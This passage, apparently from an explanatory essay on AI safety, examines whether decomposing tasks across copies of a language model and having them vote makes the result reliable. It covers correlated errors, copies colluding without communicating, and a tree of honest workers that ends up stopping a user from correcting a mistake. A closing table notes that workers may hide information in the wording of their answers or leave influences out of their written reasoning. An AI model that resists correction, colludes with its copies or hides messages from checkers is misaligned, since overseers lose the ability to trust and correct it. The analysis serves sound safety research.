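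Meyerson and colleagues found some evidence that errors were independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times. But in the full task, they found more steps with two wrong votes than independent errors would produce. Discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted removed many of these, since both tended to come from calls in which the model's reasoning had gone wrong. One step still needed 18 votes, and in sample answers for it, the model had mistaken the bottom disk of a stack for the top one.

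*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlation weakens a vote. If *N* votes have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, they are worth only this many independent votes:

> *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred votes are worth about two.

Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

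*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even stronger effect. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Errors can also spread from one step to the next. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes how misclassifying a sale can bias later decisions about which country may tax it and at what rate. In MAKER, a wrong position would likewise become the starting point for every later move.

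Christiano distinguished rare lapses from shared weaknesses when he wrote about combining copies of a person. If each copy has a destructive urge one day in a million, a large group can usually outvote the copy that has it, but voting doesn't correct a weakness that all the copies share.

Meyerson and colleagues suggest that tiny, separate steps would make it harder for agents to collude. Separation prevents agents from exchanging plans, but copies of one model may not need to. If the model always makes the same wrong move in a certain position, every copy will vote for that move without communicating. Voting therefore can't guarantee a correct answer without assuming something about how the model behaves.

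### Well-behaved workers in a badly behaved group

The group could misbehave even if security amplification kept every worker cooperative. Christiano used "cooperation" to mean being honest, following instructions and helping people notice and correct mistakes.

In his example, one worker answers the question "What does the user want?" with an honest description of the user's values. A second worker then honestly answers which behaviour is best according to those values. The tree now acts on a description of the user's values instead of following the user's instructions. If the description contains a mistake, the best action according to it might be to stop the user from correcting the mistake, even though no worker chose to resist the user.

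Something similar could happen with the trial report. Suppose a drug company runs the tree, and the root asks one worker what the company hopes the check will show. The worker replies that the company hopes the tables support the abstract. The root then asks another worker which verdict would best satisfy that hope, and the worker answers "supported". If the root returns this as its verdict, the tree has reached it without using the tables, even though both workers gave true answers.

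Isolation can make a problem that spans two workers' questions harder to notice, because neither worker sees both questions. A separate checker could read the whole record afterwards, but recognising the problem would still depend on the checker's judgement.

Christiano saw a second danger, that some methods that spread through a group because workers keep copying them might come to pursue goals of their own. He thought combining groups in the same way as individuals would probably deal with this. To avoid the problem in the example, the people asking the questions would need to understand which combinations are dangerous, and he regarded that as an open theoretical problem.

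### Common claims about decomposition

The table assumes that all the trusted parts work and that the root writes node 2's question before it receives anything derived from the abstract. "Unconditional" means that, under these assumptions, the claim holds whatever the workers do.

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The abstract can't affect the text node 2 reads | Unconditional | No permitted route leads from the abstract to node 2 |
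| Node 2 doesn't know what the abstract claims | Conditional | The worker may remember the published trial |
| A worker can't open material outside its permissions | Unconditional | Fixed code refuses the request, however the worker words it |
| A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit | Unconditional | Fixed code rejects other answers and hides the timing |
| An answer carries only what it appears to | Conditional | The worker chooses the wording and may hide information in it |
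| Workers ask sensible subquestions | Conditional | A question can follow every access rule and still miss the point |
| Node 2's answer is true | Conditional | The machinery controls what node 2 reads, not how well |
| The tree's written reasoning explains its answer | Conditional | A worker can leave out what influenced it |
| An error in one branch stays there | Conditional | A permitted answer can carry the error to the root |
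| Voting removes mistakes | Conditional | The right answer has to be the most common one at every step |
| Separate workers can't collude | Conditional | Copies of one model can act alike without communicating |
| A tree of honest workers behaves well | Conditional | The workers' questions and answers also have to combine safely |
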